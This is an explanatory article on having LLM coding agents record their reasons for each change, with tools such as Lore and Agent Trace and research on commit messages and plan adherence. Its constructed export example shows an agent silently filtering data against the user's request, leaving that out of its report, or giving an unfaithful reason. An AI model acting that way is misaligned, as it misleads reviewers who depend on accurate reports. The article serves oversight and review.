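# Recording an LLM's reasons for each change so reviewers can check them against what the user asked

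## What a recorded rationale is and which mismatches it can show

A large language model (LLM) that edits code or text can write down why it made each change and store those reasons with the change. A reviewer can then compare the reasons with what the user asked for, with the change itself, and with the stored record of the work. Most of what researchers know about this practice comes from coding agents, which are LLM-based programs such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI Codex that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and propose the result for inclusion in the project. Software is convenient for studying this practice because programmers already keep old versions of their files, with a short description of each change.

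### Changes, requests and reasons

Programmers keep those versions in a version-control system, a program that stores a project's history so that anyone on the team can go back to an earlier version. The most popular is git. After finishing a step, a programmer saves it as a *commit*, a set of changes to one or more files, with a *commit message* that describes it. Git can compare any two versions and produce a *diff*, which shows the exact lines added, removed or altered. To add commits to the shared version, a contributor usually opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one or more commits, with its own description. Reviewers read it, comment, and accept or reject it. GitHub, a site that hosts git projects, made this process popular after launching in 2008 (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*).

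A reviewer can trust the diff more than the commit message. Git computes the diff from the files, so it includes every changed line, whereas the author types the message and can omit or misstate a change.

When an LLM does the work, a reviewer may have several more texts to go on. The *request* is the user's exact wording when asking for the work. The *intent* is what the user wanted, which the request may state only in part. The *log* is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results that led to the change. It shows which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what came back. Many models also write *reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the log sometimes includes it. At the end the agent usually gives a *work report*, its account of what it did and achieved.

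*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines the rationale of a software change as the reasoning and justification behind it, including its goals, the alternatives, the trade-offs and the supporting evidence. A narrower definition is more useful for changes made by a model. Here the *rationale* is the set of reasons that the model states for a change, and a *rationale record* is a rationale stored so that it stays attached to the change it explains. A rationale in this sense is a piece of text, and it may or may not match what went on inside the model.

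A rationale record is also much shorter than a log. In *Lore*, a proposal for putting decision records into commit messages, Stetsenko (2026) writes that the conversation behind a single feature may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), while the record distilled from it fits in about a dozen lines. Shortening makes the record readable but can also leave out information.

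### One change, three records

The following example is constructed. A company exports its account data every night, starting at 5 a.m. The export takes 94 minutes, so the file arrives too late for the people who need it at six. A user writes to a coding agent: "Make the nightly export finish before 6 a.m. The data must stay unchanged." The agent alters one line of the database query:

```
- SELECT * FROM accounts
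+ SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE status = 'active'
```

The export now takes 31 minutes, so the company gets its file on time, but some of its customers are missing from it. The tests pass because their sample data contains no inactive accounts. In all three variants below, the agent makes this same edit, and only the rationale record differs.

In variant one, the model records this rationale: "Restricted the query to active accounts. Assumption: the recipients do not need inactive ones." The user asked for unchanged data, and this candid record shows that the model decided some of it was dispensable. This is a *request mismatch*, meaning the rationale shows that the model pursued something other than what the user asked for. A reviewer needs the verbatim request to see the mismatch, because the record would look fine against a colleague's paraphrase such as "speed up the nightly export".

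Suppose the user had written only the first sentence, about 6 a.m. Then nothing in the request would forbid the filter, although the user would almost certainly have objected to it. The mismatch would be between the change and the user's intent, so the reviewer could not resolve it by reading more carefully, and someone would have to ask the user. The record would still help, because it states the doubtful assumption in a sentence that the user can answer with yes or no.

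In **variant two**, the record reads: "Rewrote the account query. Run time falls from 94 to 31 minutes; all tests pass." This is all true, but it doesn't mention the filter, so a reviewer who compares the record with the request finds a success. A reviewer who also opens the diff finds a condition that the record doesn't account for. This is a *change mismatch*, in which the rationale or the work report doesn't match the diff or the log.

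A reviewer can check claims about the files against the diff, but needs the log to check "all tests pass", because running a test doesn't change the code. If the model had added "the exported data is identical", it would have made an *unsupported claim*, a statement about the work that the diff and log contradict or do not establish. The diff contradicts this claim, but even without the filter, the claim would be unsupported if the log held no comparison of the old and new exports. The omission is easy to catch in a one-line diff but not in a change across forty files, and nothing in the record shows the reviewer where to look.

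In the third variant, the record reads, "Restricted the query to active accounts, because the project's data-retention notes advise against exporting dormant customers' records." Suppose those notes exist and the log shows that the agent opened them. The record then matches both the diff and the log. It still conflicts with the user's request, but it gives a credible reason for the conflict, and a reviewer might well decide that the notes take priority over the request and approve the change.

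Suppose also that the notes had no influence, and the model would have added the filter anyway because it was the quickest option under the time limit. This is a *process mismatch*, meaning that the stated reason is not what led the model to make the change. (A stated reason that did influence the change is *faithful*.) Reviewers can't detect a process mismatch from documents alone. It takes an experiment on the model, such as running the same task many times with the notes and many times without them, and counting how often the filter appears. If it appears equally often, the notes probably weren't driving the choice. But the result could be the same if the notes and the time limit were each enough on their own to make the model add the filter, and this comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

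If a team believed the record, it would correct its retention notes, but the next night-time job would still lose its inactive accounts.

One record can contain several mismatches, as variant three does. A bad change can also have a record with no mismatches, because a model can do what the user asked, describe the change accurately, give its real reason, and still introduce a bug. The three comparisons test the account of the work, so the work itself still needs ordinary review and testing. Besides code, the comparisons apply to any other text that people keep in versions. NSIDC's *Glossary*, a training page on git, lists notes and documentation alongside code as things to track.

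### Why people seldom wrote their reasons down

The idea of storing reasons with designs predates git. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed *issue-based information systems*, or IBIS, a way to lay out an argument when many parties have a stake in a decision. *A Comparative Study on Cost and Benefit of Capturing Design Rationale* (Kato and Hori, 2004) describes the three kinds of node in IBIS. An *issue* is a question to settle, a *position* is a possible answer, and an *argument* supports or opposes a position. For the nightly export, the issue would be how to finish by six. The positions might be to start the job earlier, speed up the database, or leave out inactive accounts. The recorded argument against leaving out inactive accounts would be that the data must stay unchanged.

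A line of research on *design rationale* followed, with its own notations and software. According to *Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology*, it arose in reaction to approaches to software design that left the process behind the finished product entirely implicit. Recording design rationale did not become everyday practice. Kato and Hori attribute this to how much work it took, benefits that were hard to see, and the difficulty of using the records afterwards.

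Kato and Hori also tried to measure how long it takes to record rationale. Nine graduate students in aerospace engineering read e-mails about the radio equipment of a small satellite and wrote out the rationale in three notations: IBIS, *Questions, Options and Criteria*, and the researchers' own scheme, which had only issues and decisions. Kato and Hori expected their scheme to take the least time. The students were fastest with Questions, Options and Criteria, but they captured the fewest issues with it and spent the most time per issue. They spent the least time per issue with the researchers' scheme. The experiment was small, and every student used the notations in the same order, so practice may explain some of the speed with Questions, Options and Criteria, which came last. The experiment also didn't test whether the records helped anyone later.

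Michael Nygard cut the form down to something a busy team might keep up. In Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), he described the *architecture decision record*, a text file of one or two pages, stored in the project itself, with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. He worried that newcomers who couldn't find out why a decision was made would either accept it blindly or reverse it blindly, and that either could do damage. When a team changes its mind, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so the history stays readable. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, still recommends the form with a few additions, including a list of the serious alternatives and a note on how confident the team was.

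Decision records suit large decisions. Stetsenko points out that small choices, such as how one function handles errors, are far more numerous, and that teams lose them most often. Nobody would open a decision record for one condition in one query. The natural place to record a choice of that size is the commit message.

Later papers often repeat the figure that about 44% of human-written commit messages leave out what changed, why, or both. It comes from *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), for which Tian, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,597 messages from five open-source Java projects by hand. They counted a message as good if it gave both *what* changed and *why*. On average across the projects, about 56% of messages were good, 28% lacked the why, 12% lacked the what, and the remaining few lacked both. The share of good messages ranged from about 42% in the weakest project to about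 82% in the best.

Tian and colleagues used a lenient standard. They accepted a link to a bug report as a reason, and they excused messages such as "fix typo" whose reason is obvious. They also chose active, popular projects because they expected good messages there. So 44% is not an estimate for software in general, where the figure may well be higher.

A stricter count supports that suspicion. Sun and colleagues took 63 commits from the same collection and looked for each element of the rationale in the commit messages and the related pull requests, bug reports, review comments and code comments. They found the goal of the change in 60 of the commit messages, but the need for it, meaning what made the change necessary, in only 10. The need was recorded elsewhere for another 24 commits and nowhere in the material for the remaining 29. They found rejected alternatives for 9 commits, never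 in the commit message. One message from OkHttp, a Java library for web requests, reads "Dropping ALPN support", ALPN being a feature of encrypted connections. The message doesn't give the reason, a concurrency bug that crashed programs on one version of Android, which is recorded in a code comment and two separate bug reports.

Tian and colleagues attribute poor commit messages to a lack of time and motivation, which fits what Kato and Hori wrote about design rationale eighteen years earlier. The incentive is weak because the person committing a change does the work today, while the benefit goes to someone else who may need the reason in three years, or never. People also explained their changes in meetings and in the corridor, and as long as they stayed on the project, others could ask them.

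### Cheap to write, still costly to check

A model can write a paragraph of reasons with every edit with almost no effort. Coding agents already write at length. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that in repositories where both Claude Code and people commit, the typical message is 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people.

More of those messages contain a reason, too, though this depends on the agent. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, retrained an automatic classifier from the study by Tian and colleagues and ran it on 2,823 commit messages from agents. (Their literature review credits the 44% to "Imtiaz et al.", but the reference they cite is the Tian study.) The classifier found both a what and a why in 70.4% of the messages overall, 79.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent, and only 31.3% of those from OpenAI Codex.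 The overall figure doesn't establish that agents do better than the human 56%, because the agents' messages all came from security-related pull requests in other projects, and a program labelled them.

A more serious limit is that the classifier checks whether a reason is present, not whether it is true, so the record in variant three would pass. A message can also score well on measures of description quality without giving any reason for the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. It found that the agents' commit messages scored slightly higher on semantic similarity (0.72 against 0.68), while their pull-request summaries matched the underlying commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). Stetsenko complains that agents typically just summarise the diff, which the reviewer already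 has.

Stetsenko expects that agents can do better, because when they commit they still have the constraints and rejected options in their working context and need only write them out, so "the overhead is review, not authoring". *Lore* is an untested proposal, but it seems right on this point, and the overhead is considerable. Each sentence in a record is another claim to compare with the request, the diff or the log, and a 73-word message holds more claims than a 10-word one. Stetsenko concedes the risk that people will approve low-quality records without reading them.

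Some evidence suggests that reviewers currently give little weight to whether a change comes with reasons. Rabbi and colleagues found that 45.6% of agent messages stating both what changed and why belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of other agent messages. Part of that gap comes from the mix of agents, since Codex wrote few messages with both and had most of its work merged. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also reports no strong link between message quality and acceptance.

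Kamalı and colleagues argue that AI reduces the effort of writing code but increases the effort of reviewing it, and they cite findings that AI-generated contributions go through more rounds of review than human ones. They also name missing rationale as the main difficulty for reviewers. A recorded rationale supplies the missing reasons, but the reviewer still has to open the diff to find the filter in variant two, and reading the diff will not be enough for variant three.

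## What to record for each change and where to keep it

A team that wants its agents to record their reasons could store a summary generated from the diff, a structured record of the decision, or the complete log. A reviewer can learn different things from each.

A diff summary is the easiest record to produce. Tools such as aicommits, an open-source program that Stetsenko cites, pass the diff to a model and use its description as the commit message. For the nightly export, such a tool might write "Export active accounts only". That message gives no reason for the change, and the tool never had the user's request to compare the change with. But the message does name the filter, which the agent's own record in variant two left out. A tool that receives only the changed lines has little else to describe, so its summary is a decent check on the agent's own record.

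The full log contains far more, including the user's request. A reviewer can use it to check whether the tests ran and whether the agent compared the old export with the new one, but reading a whole log can easily take longer than reading the diff.

A decision record is short and can include information that a diff doesn't, such as an option the agent dropped or a limit that another system imposes. But the model under review chooses what goes into the record, so it works best as a guide to where the reviewer should look, with the diff and the log as the evidence.

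### Lore, field by field

Lore stores its decision records as *git trailers*, which are "Key: value" lines at the end of a commit message. Git can search trailers by itself, so a team needs no other software. In Stetsenko's example, a program dropped its users' sessions without warning during long operations. Users log in through an authentication service that issues tokens (temporary login credentials), and the problem began when a token expired.

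The commit message opens with the purpose, "Prevent silent session drops during long-running operations". A short body explains that the authentication service returns inconsistent error codes for expired tokens, so the new code treats every error from 400 to 499 as a possible expiry and immediately fetches a fresh token. The trailers contain the remaining information. The last column of the table below is an addition to Lore.

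| Trailer | Content in the example | What a reviewer could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The service can't report whether a token is still valid; requests with a valid token must not become slower | The service's documentation; a timing test |
| Rejected | Tokens that last 24 hours, because of security policy; a refresh on a timer, because of a race condition | The policy; the log, if the agent tried the timer |
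| Confidence | High | Nothing directly |
| Scope-risk (how much the change could break) | Narrow | The code that depends on the changed lines |
| Reversibility | Clean | The diff |
| Directive | Keep the broad error handling until someone has verified how the service behaves | The diff, for how broad the handling is |
| Tested | One refresh of an expired token, in a unit test | The log |
| Not-tested | An authentication service that takes over 500 milliseconds to start | The log |

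A further trailer, Related, points to other commits by their identifiers.

Without this record, the broad error handling looks careless, so a reviewer might ask for a narrower version, or a later agent might write one unprompted. Narrowing it would make sessions start dropping again, which the Directive trailer is meant to prevent.

The message doesn't contain the user's request. Stetsenko calls its first line the "intent line", but when an agent writes the commit, that line is the agent's version of the purpose. If the user had asked the program to log people out as soon as a token expired, the message would look just as convincing, and a reviewer who had only the Lore record couldn't tell that the change didn't match the request.

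This gap makes sense because Lore is mainly meant to inform later agents. Before changing a file, an agent runs a command that loads past decisions about the file, including rejected options, so that it doesn't try those options again. Another command lists constraints that may be out of date. Stetsenko concedes that Lore is mainly useful across sessions and agents, and that the format "does not solve the trust problem; it makes trust auditable".

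Stetsenko has proposed a study to validate Lore but has not run it. Two teams would work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with Conventional Commits, a common format that labels each commit message by type, such as "fix" or "feature". The study would measure how often agents complete their tasks, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how often they propose an approach the team has already rejected, and how many rounds of review precede a merge. Only the last measure concerns reviewers, and it would be hard to interpret, because there could be fewer rounds either if reviewers found their answers in the records or if they stopped asking questions. Since only one team would use each method, any difference in results could also come from the teams themselves.

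### From a line of code to the conversation behind it

Other projects leave the reasons in the log and concentrate on helping people find the right part of it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the AI code editor of that name, specifies a common format for recording which lines a model wrote. For the export example, a record could look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "<unique identifier>",
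  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T16:20:00Z",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "<commit hash>"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "export/accounts.sql",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<link to the conversation>",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "<provider/model>"},
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 12,
        "content_hash": "<fingerprint of line 12>"
      }]
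    }]
  }]
}
```

The record groups line ranges by file and, within each file, by the conversation that produced them. It lists the contributor as human, AI, mixed, or unknown. The model identifier gives the provider and the exact model.

Suppose that months later a colleague wants to know where the filter on line 12 came from. She runs `git blame`, which names the commit that last changed a given line. She looks up the Agent Trace record for that commit and file, finds the range that contains the line, and follows its link to the conversation. The line numbers are from the file as it stood at that commit, so if the line has moved since, she needs its old number, which `git blame` can also report. The content hash helps with code that has moved between files. It's a short string computed from the text of the range, so a program can compute it again elsewhere and look for a match. The match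 fails if anyone has edited the range.

The conversation link is optional, so a team can comply fully with Agent Trace and store nothing about reasons. Cursor's minimal valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file. It has no link, model or commit hash, so the colleague couldn't match it to the result of `git blame`.

The specification is still an early draft, labelled version 0.1.0 and "RFC" (request for comments). Its schema allows only one dot in a version number, so it rejects the "0.1.0" in Cursor's own examples. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the company that makes Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and others as supporters, but such support doesn't show how many projects use the format. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology guide, reported "early interest" from teams and rated the format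 "Assess", which means worth examining rather than ready to adopt.

Git AI, another of the supporters, is a working open-source extension to git. According to a notice on its website, it is now part of OpenAI. Git AI runs a small program, called a hook, before and after each of the agent's tool calls, and after an edit the hook marks the new lines as AI-written. When the user commits, Git AI combines these marks into a *git note*, a text that git attaches to a commit without changing its message. The note lists the line ranges from each agent session, with the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full session. The sessions are stored outside git, on the developer's machine, in Git AI's cloud or on a company's own server. Thoughtworks' *Git AI* (2026) gave the program the same "Assess" rating.

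Entire, a start-up founded by the former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, stores the log itself. Whenever someone commits, it saves a *checkpoint* containing the prompts, the transcript, the tool activity, the list of changed files and the split between human-written and AI-written lines. It then adds the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message as a trailer. A session can lead to many checkpoints, each of which may also draw on other sessions. Entire later announced Entire Blame, a feature that traces a line of code to the session and prompt behind it.

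Dohmke expects to do more than help people look things up. ITPro's *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke’s startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* describes his company's new code-hosting site, where agents evaluate each change. He says developers "can merge the code without needing to look at the code itself" once every evaluation passes. In the export example every test passes, so the evaluating agents would need to compare the diff with the words "The data must stay unchanged". A stored log makes that comparison possible, but somebody still has to set up the comparison.

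### The fields that expose mismatches

Lore's trailers cover part of what a reviewer needs for the comparisons, and Entire's checkpoints cover another part, because they include the prompts. A record meant for detecting mismatches needs both, and a few additions. Here is one for variant one of the export example, written as a commit message:

```
Shorten the nightly account export

The account query now returns active accounts only.

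Request: Make the nightly export finish before 6 a.m. The data must
  stay unchanged.
Interpretation: The file must be ready by 6 a.m. "Data" means the
  accounts that the recipients work with.
Assumption: The recipients do not need inactive accounts | not checked
Rejected: Start the job before 5 a.m. | the day's bookings arrive at 5
Rejected: Add a database index | needs administrator rights
Beyond-request: No other files. The export loses inactive accounts.
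Tested: Test suite passes | log step 41
Tested: One timed run, 31 minutes | log step 44
Not-tested: Whether the old and new exports hold the same accounts
Log: session 318
```

A program should copy the *request* from the log, because a model that misread it would probably paraphrase it wrongly too. The program should also copy any later messages in which the user corrected or extended the task. If the text is long, the record can quote the relevant passage and link to the rest. The model chooses that passage, so the reviewer should be able to open the original.

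The *interpretation* goes directly below the request so a reviewer can read the two together. In the example, the user wrote "the data", and the model narrowed it to the accounts the recipients work with. A reviewer can object to that interpretation without knowing anything about databases.

An *assumption* is something the model relied on without confirming it. Lore's Constraint trailer doesn't separate what the agent verified from what it guessed. A constraint such as "The service can't report whether a token is still valid" could come from the documentation, a failed attempt or a guess. Each assumption in the template is therefore followed by its source or the words "not checked".

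*Rejected alternatives* show what the model prioritized. Here it decided against adding a database index because that needed administrator rights, which the user might have been happy to grant. The commits that Sun and colleagues examined show that people seldom write such reasons down.

The *beyond-request* field covers anything the model changed that the user didn't ask for. A program can list the files in the diff, and the model then has to explain any that the request doesn't obviously involve. The field also has to cover the effects of changes, because a list of files wouldn't expose the filter, which alters one line in exactly the file where a reviewer would expect a change.

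*Tested* and *not tested* are the easiest to verify if each test has a pointer to the log step where it ran. The untested items deserve as much attention as the tested ones. In the example, the last untested item shows that nobody has checked the user's second sentence.

Every trailer in Lore is optional, which keeps small commits short but makes a missing trailer ambiguous. If a message has no Not-tested line, the agent may have tested everything or may have skipped the question. For these comparisons, it's better to require every field and accept "none" as an answer. The agent in variant two would then have had to write "Beyond-request: none", which the diff contradicts. The reviewer would know where to find that false statement, instead of having to look for an omission that could be anywhere.

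Reviewers still need to check the fields, because the template can't make a model candid and models make errors when they report on their own work. The template omits Lore's Confidence, Scope-risk and Reversibility trailers because they help a team decide how closely to review a change, not whether the account of it is accurate. It also assumes one record per commit, although an agent can attach a reason to each action too.

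### How records get lost

Stetsenko argues that a commit message can't get out of sync with the code, because git combines them in one unchangeable object. This is true of any single commit, but teams often replace commits with new ones before merging, and the record is then lost unless a person or tool copies it to the new commits.

Git identifies each commit by a *hash*, a string computed from the commit's contents, its message and its place in the history. A *rebase* replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, which gives each commit a new hash. A *squash* merges several commits into one. Both are routine, and they affect each storage method differently.

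**Commit trailers** are part of the commit message, so they normally survive a rebase. A squash can lose them, because the site hosting the project may write a new message. Entire warns that some hosts remove trailers when squashing, after which it can't link the merged commit to its checkpoint. On GitLab, a team can prevent this by changing the message template to include the messages of all the squashed commits. This keeps the records but puts them all in one message, so a reviewer may struggle to tell which record explains which lines.

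Rewording a commit carries the same risk. In the bug report *Rewording commits can silently break Entire linkage when Entire-Checkpoint trailers are dropped*, SvenMeyer describes rewording three commits, all of which lost their link to the agent session. Two neighbouring commits that went through the same rewrite kept theirs. He got no warning. A Lore record would disappear in the same way if someone replaced the whole commit message.

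**Git notes** leave the commit message clean, but each note is attached to one commit hash. Entire decided against them for this reason, and also because an ordinary `git push` doesn't send notes and hosting sites support them unevenly. Git AI uses notes anyway. When it detects a rebase, squash or similar operation, it attaches the notes to the new commits, typically within 5 to 100 milliseconds. It lists a few gaps, including `git mv`. Merges on the hosting site are harder to handle because they happen outside Git AI's program on the developer's machine. An earlier version of Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations* told users to run a repair command by hand after such merges. When hundreds of developers write notes at once, their writes can also interfere with each other, so Git AI offers a hosted store for teams of that size.

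**Side files** are ordinary files in the project, like Nygard's decision records. They survive a rebase or squash along with the code. However, someone has to keep them up to date, and Stetsenko notes that they routinely go stale. A side file also needs to identify the change it explains, and if it does so by commit hash, a rebase breaks the reference. Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through rebases, and Cursor allows Agent Trace records to use it.

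Entire's checkpoints combine two of these methods. The trailer holds an identifier that doesn't depend on the commit hash, and the log is stored in the same git repository but apart from the code. Entire's *Checkpoint Storage* explains that each checkpoint now gets its own named pointer in git, so several agents can save at once without competing for a shared branch. A team can also send checkpoints to a separate repository or keep them on the developer's machine, but either choice can leave a reviewer with a trailer for a checkpoint they can't access. The same problem can happen by accident, and Entire lists cases in which checkpoints from a contributor's copy of the project never reach the team's checkpoint store.

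**Linking to logs on a server** keeps the repository small, but reviewers can lose access if the provider deletes old conversations or the company cancels its subscription, and some may have no account. A Git AI link to a session on a developer's own laptop is useless to everyone else. A team that will need the recorded reasons in three years should keep its own copy of the logs.

### Secrets and later editing

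Logs hold whatever the agent read, which can include passwords, customer records and the contents of configuration files. If the logs are in the repository, everyone who can read the code can read them too, and in a public project anyone can read the code.

Entire's *Security & Privacy* describes how the company tries to remove such material before it saves a checkpoint. The company uses nine layers of filtering, six of which always run. One layer targets strings that seem random. It removes any run of ten or more letters and digits whose Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the characters are, exceeds 4.5 bits per character. If the calculation uses the string's own characters, as is usual, a string of *n* characters can have at most log₂ *n* bits per character. That is about 4.46 for 22 characters, so this layer would miss any password shorter than 23 characters, however random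 it is. Other layers detect known key formats, passwords inside web and database addresses, and values next to names such as `DB_PASSWORD`.

Entire acknowledges that its filtering misses some sensitive data. It doesn't scan images, so a screenshot of a customer's account goes into the repository intact. Filters for e-mail addresses and phone numbers are off unless a team turns them on. An optional model that finds people's names works only with the older way of storing checkpoints, not with the current default. The company calls the filtering "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and recommends a private repository for sensitive work.

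Filtering also has a small downside for the comparisons. If the user pasted a key into the request, the stored copy no longer matches the original exactly, and an overly broad filter could delete something the reviewer needed. This is a reason to mark each removal visibly, as Entire does.

A developer with the right permissions can also edit a record later by rewriting commit messages, replacing notes or overwriting checkpoints. Agent Trace's content hash doesn't protect against this. Cursor's examples use murmur3, a fast function for recognising identical text, and an attacker can easily produce different text with the same hash. The hash also covers only the code, not the conversation.

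A digital signature offers better protection because anyone can check whether the text has changed since it was signed. Entire signs checkpoints if the developer has already set up signing for ordinary commits. If signing fails, it saves the checkpoint unsigned so that the log isn't lost, and writes a warning to a local file. A reviewer who relies on signatures therefore has to check for missing ones. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that may change or lapse), proposes a common signed format for agent conversations, covering messages, tool calls and reasoning. A signature can't prove that the log was complete when it was signed, or that the reasons in it are true.

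It makes sense for most teams to put the short record in the commit message, where reviewers and later agents will see it, and to keep the log in a store with restricted access. A stable identifier in a trailer can link the two. An automatic check after each merge can confirm that the final commit still has its record and that the identifier leads to a log.

### How much of the model's reasoning the log contains

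A log can record every action and still contain little of the model's reasoning text. The agent program runs the model's tool calls itself, so it can store every command and result. But a commercial model generates its reasoning text on the provider's computers, and the program can save only the part the provider sends back.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally returned summaries of their newest models' reasoning instead of the raw text. People who ran an openly downloadable model such as DeepSeek-R1 could store the full text. Providers can change these terms with each new model, so a team should check whether its own logs contain the full reasoning or a summary before relying on them.

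Product descriptions don't always make this clear. Git AI advertises access to "the prompt, the model, the reasoning" behind each line, but the reasoning in a session is whatever the agent program received. Entire's list of session contents includes prompts, responses, tool calls, shell commands and file operations, but doesn't mention reasoning text.

This loss matters mostly for process mismatches, where the reasoning text might supply a clue. A reviewer can find request and change mismatches without that text. Suppose the raw text for the export said "Dropping inactive accounts is the quickest way to get under an hour", and the provider's summary said "Considered ways to speed up the query". The raw text would give a reviewer grounds to doubt the story about the data-retention notes in variant three, but the summary would not. The record should therefore state whether the log holds raw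 reasoning text, a summary or neither, because a search for "inactive" that finds nothing means something different in each case.

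## When to ask for the reasons, and how asking alters the change

A team can ask an agent for its reasons before it edits anything, with each action, or after it finishes. In the export example, the timing determines whether a reviewer first sees the filter as a proposal, as a command the agent is about to run, or as a line in a finished commit. The timing can also change what the agent does, because anything a model writes before it acts becomes part of its input.

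*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was locked, had the model reason about each version, and then swapped the reasoning. The agent never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for that version, but it moved the file in 39 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version. Swapping the history while keeping the reasoning changed the outcome in at most two pairs, so in these cases the written reasoning affected the outcome far more than the history did. However, editing only the sentences about the lock changed just one move, and in another set of episodes swapping the reasoning made little difference.

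### A plan before the first edit

A misunderstanding is easiest to correct in the plan. If the agent proposes to leave inactive accounts out of the export, the user can refuse in one sentence and nobody has to undo anything. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, ezyang describes building a type checker for PyTorch programs entirely with AI and recommends a plan whenever the model might misread the prompt. The plan is shorter than the code, so a programmer can check more quickly whether the model will do the right thing. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who reviews the plan first partly to save the tokens that a wrong start would use.

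Some agent programs enforce this order. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that in plan mode, the agent can read files but can't edit source code until the user approves the plan, except in interactive sessions where the user can bypass permissions. The handbook recommends that a plan list what it excludes, every file or system that will change, any open decisions, and the tests for each result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes a developer who puts the limits in one line: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes."

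A rule that the plan must come before any change has to cover every way of changing a file. Varun (2026) points out in *Before the First Edit?* that a program that watches for calls to the editing tool can miss a change the agent makes through a shell command. In Varun's last experiment, agents changed Python source in 15 of 76 runs, and the plan came first every time. But all 15 changes went through the editing tool, so the experiment didn't test changes made through the shell.

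Agents also depart from plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research program that fixes reported bugs, using four models. SWE-agent's standard instructions give a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored how many of these phases each run contained, whether they came in the right order, and whether the agent added others. Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four. But some departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the report probably already contained enough to find the fault.

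That plan was generic and came from SWE-agent's designers. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write their own plans. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, agents carried out all the steps in the declared order in 25.4% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23.5% with Qwen3.6-35B and 12.1% with Gemma-4-26B. Plans of six or seven steps fared worse than plans of four or five. The measure is strict, since one missed step fails the whole run. The program that judged the runs is also imprecise. On 100 runs of a different benchmark, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the annotators agreed with each other only slightly better (0.35). The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but reviewers would be unwise to treat an approved plan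 as a description of what the agent did.

The check by Oota and colleagues allows extra actions between the planned steps, so it would pass an agent that completed its plan but also did unplanned work. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) looked for unplanned file changes. In their workflow for Claude Code, the user approves a plan, and each task names the files the agent may change. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compares the project's files with their earlier state, and it should stop work if it finds an undeclared change. In nine features from Abdo and Brom's own projects, the coordinator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four of those cases. Most of the 11 came from requests Abdo and Brom made midway or from the computing environment, and the agents doing the edits mostly kept to their files. The coordinator also recorded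 some undeclared changes as clean, so 11 is a minimum. It would be better to have an ordinary program compare the files and decide whether to stop, since the comparison only involves two lists.

None of these measures would catch the filter. Suppose the approved plan reads, "Speed up the account query in `export/accounts.sql`, then time the export." The agent completes both steps in order and edits only the declared file. The plan would have helped only if it had specified how to speed up the query and that the data must stay unchanged.

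Planning is less certain to be worth the effort than its popularity suggests. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, who reported that agents were more reliable when they wrote specifications first, but that planning and review took more work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question.

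### A reason with every action

A plan can't explain decisions that the agent makes after it has seen how the code behaves. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can draw up a revised plan when a test failure or a change of scope overtakes the old one. For smaller decisions, the program that runs the agent can require a reason with every action. The shell tool then takes three arguments instead of one: the command, a reason, and a type from a fixed list. Seven types cover most of the work:

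| Type | What the agent declares | Example from the export |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | It is reading and will change nothing | Open the account query |
| `change-state` | It is changing something that belongs to the result | Write the filter into the query |
| `test-hypothesis` | It is testing a belief that could prove false | Time a trial export without inactive accounts |
| `verify` | It is confirming finished work | Run the test suite |
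| `setup` | It is preparing the ground | Install a timing tool |
| `revert` | It is undoing a change that proved wrong | Take out a failed rewrite of the query |
| `cleanup` | It is deleting its own temporary files | Delete the trial export |

The program rejects any command that lacks a valid type or a reason, so the log has no unexplained steps. The type depends on the agent's purpose, which a reader can't always infer from the command. Running the tests counts as `test-hypothesis` if the purpose is to check for a particular expected failure, and as `verify` if it is only to confirm that the work is finished. The editing tools need a reason but no type, because their purpose is obvious.

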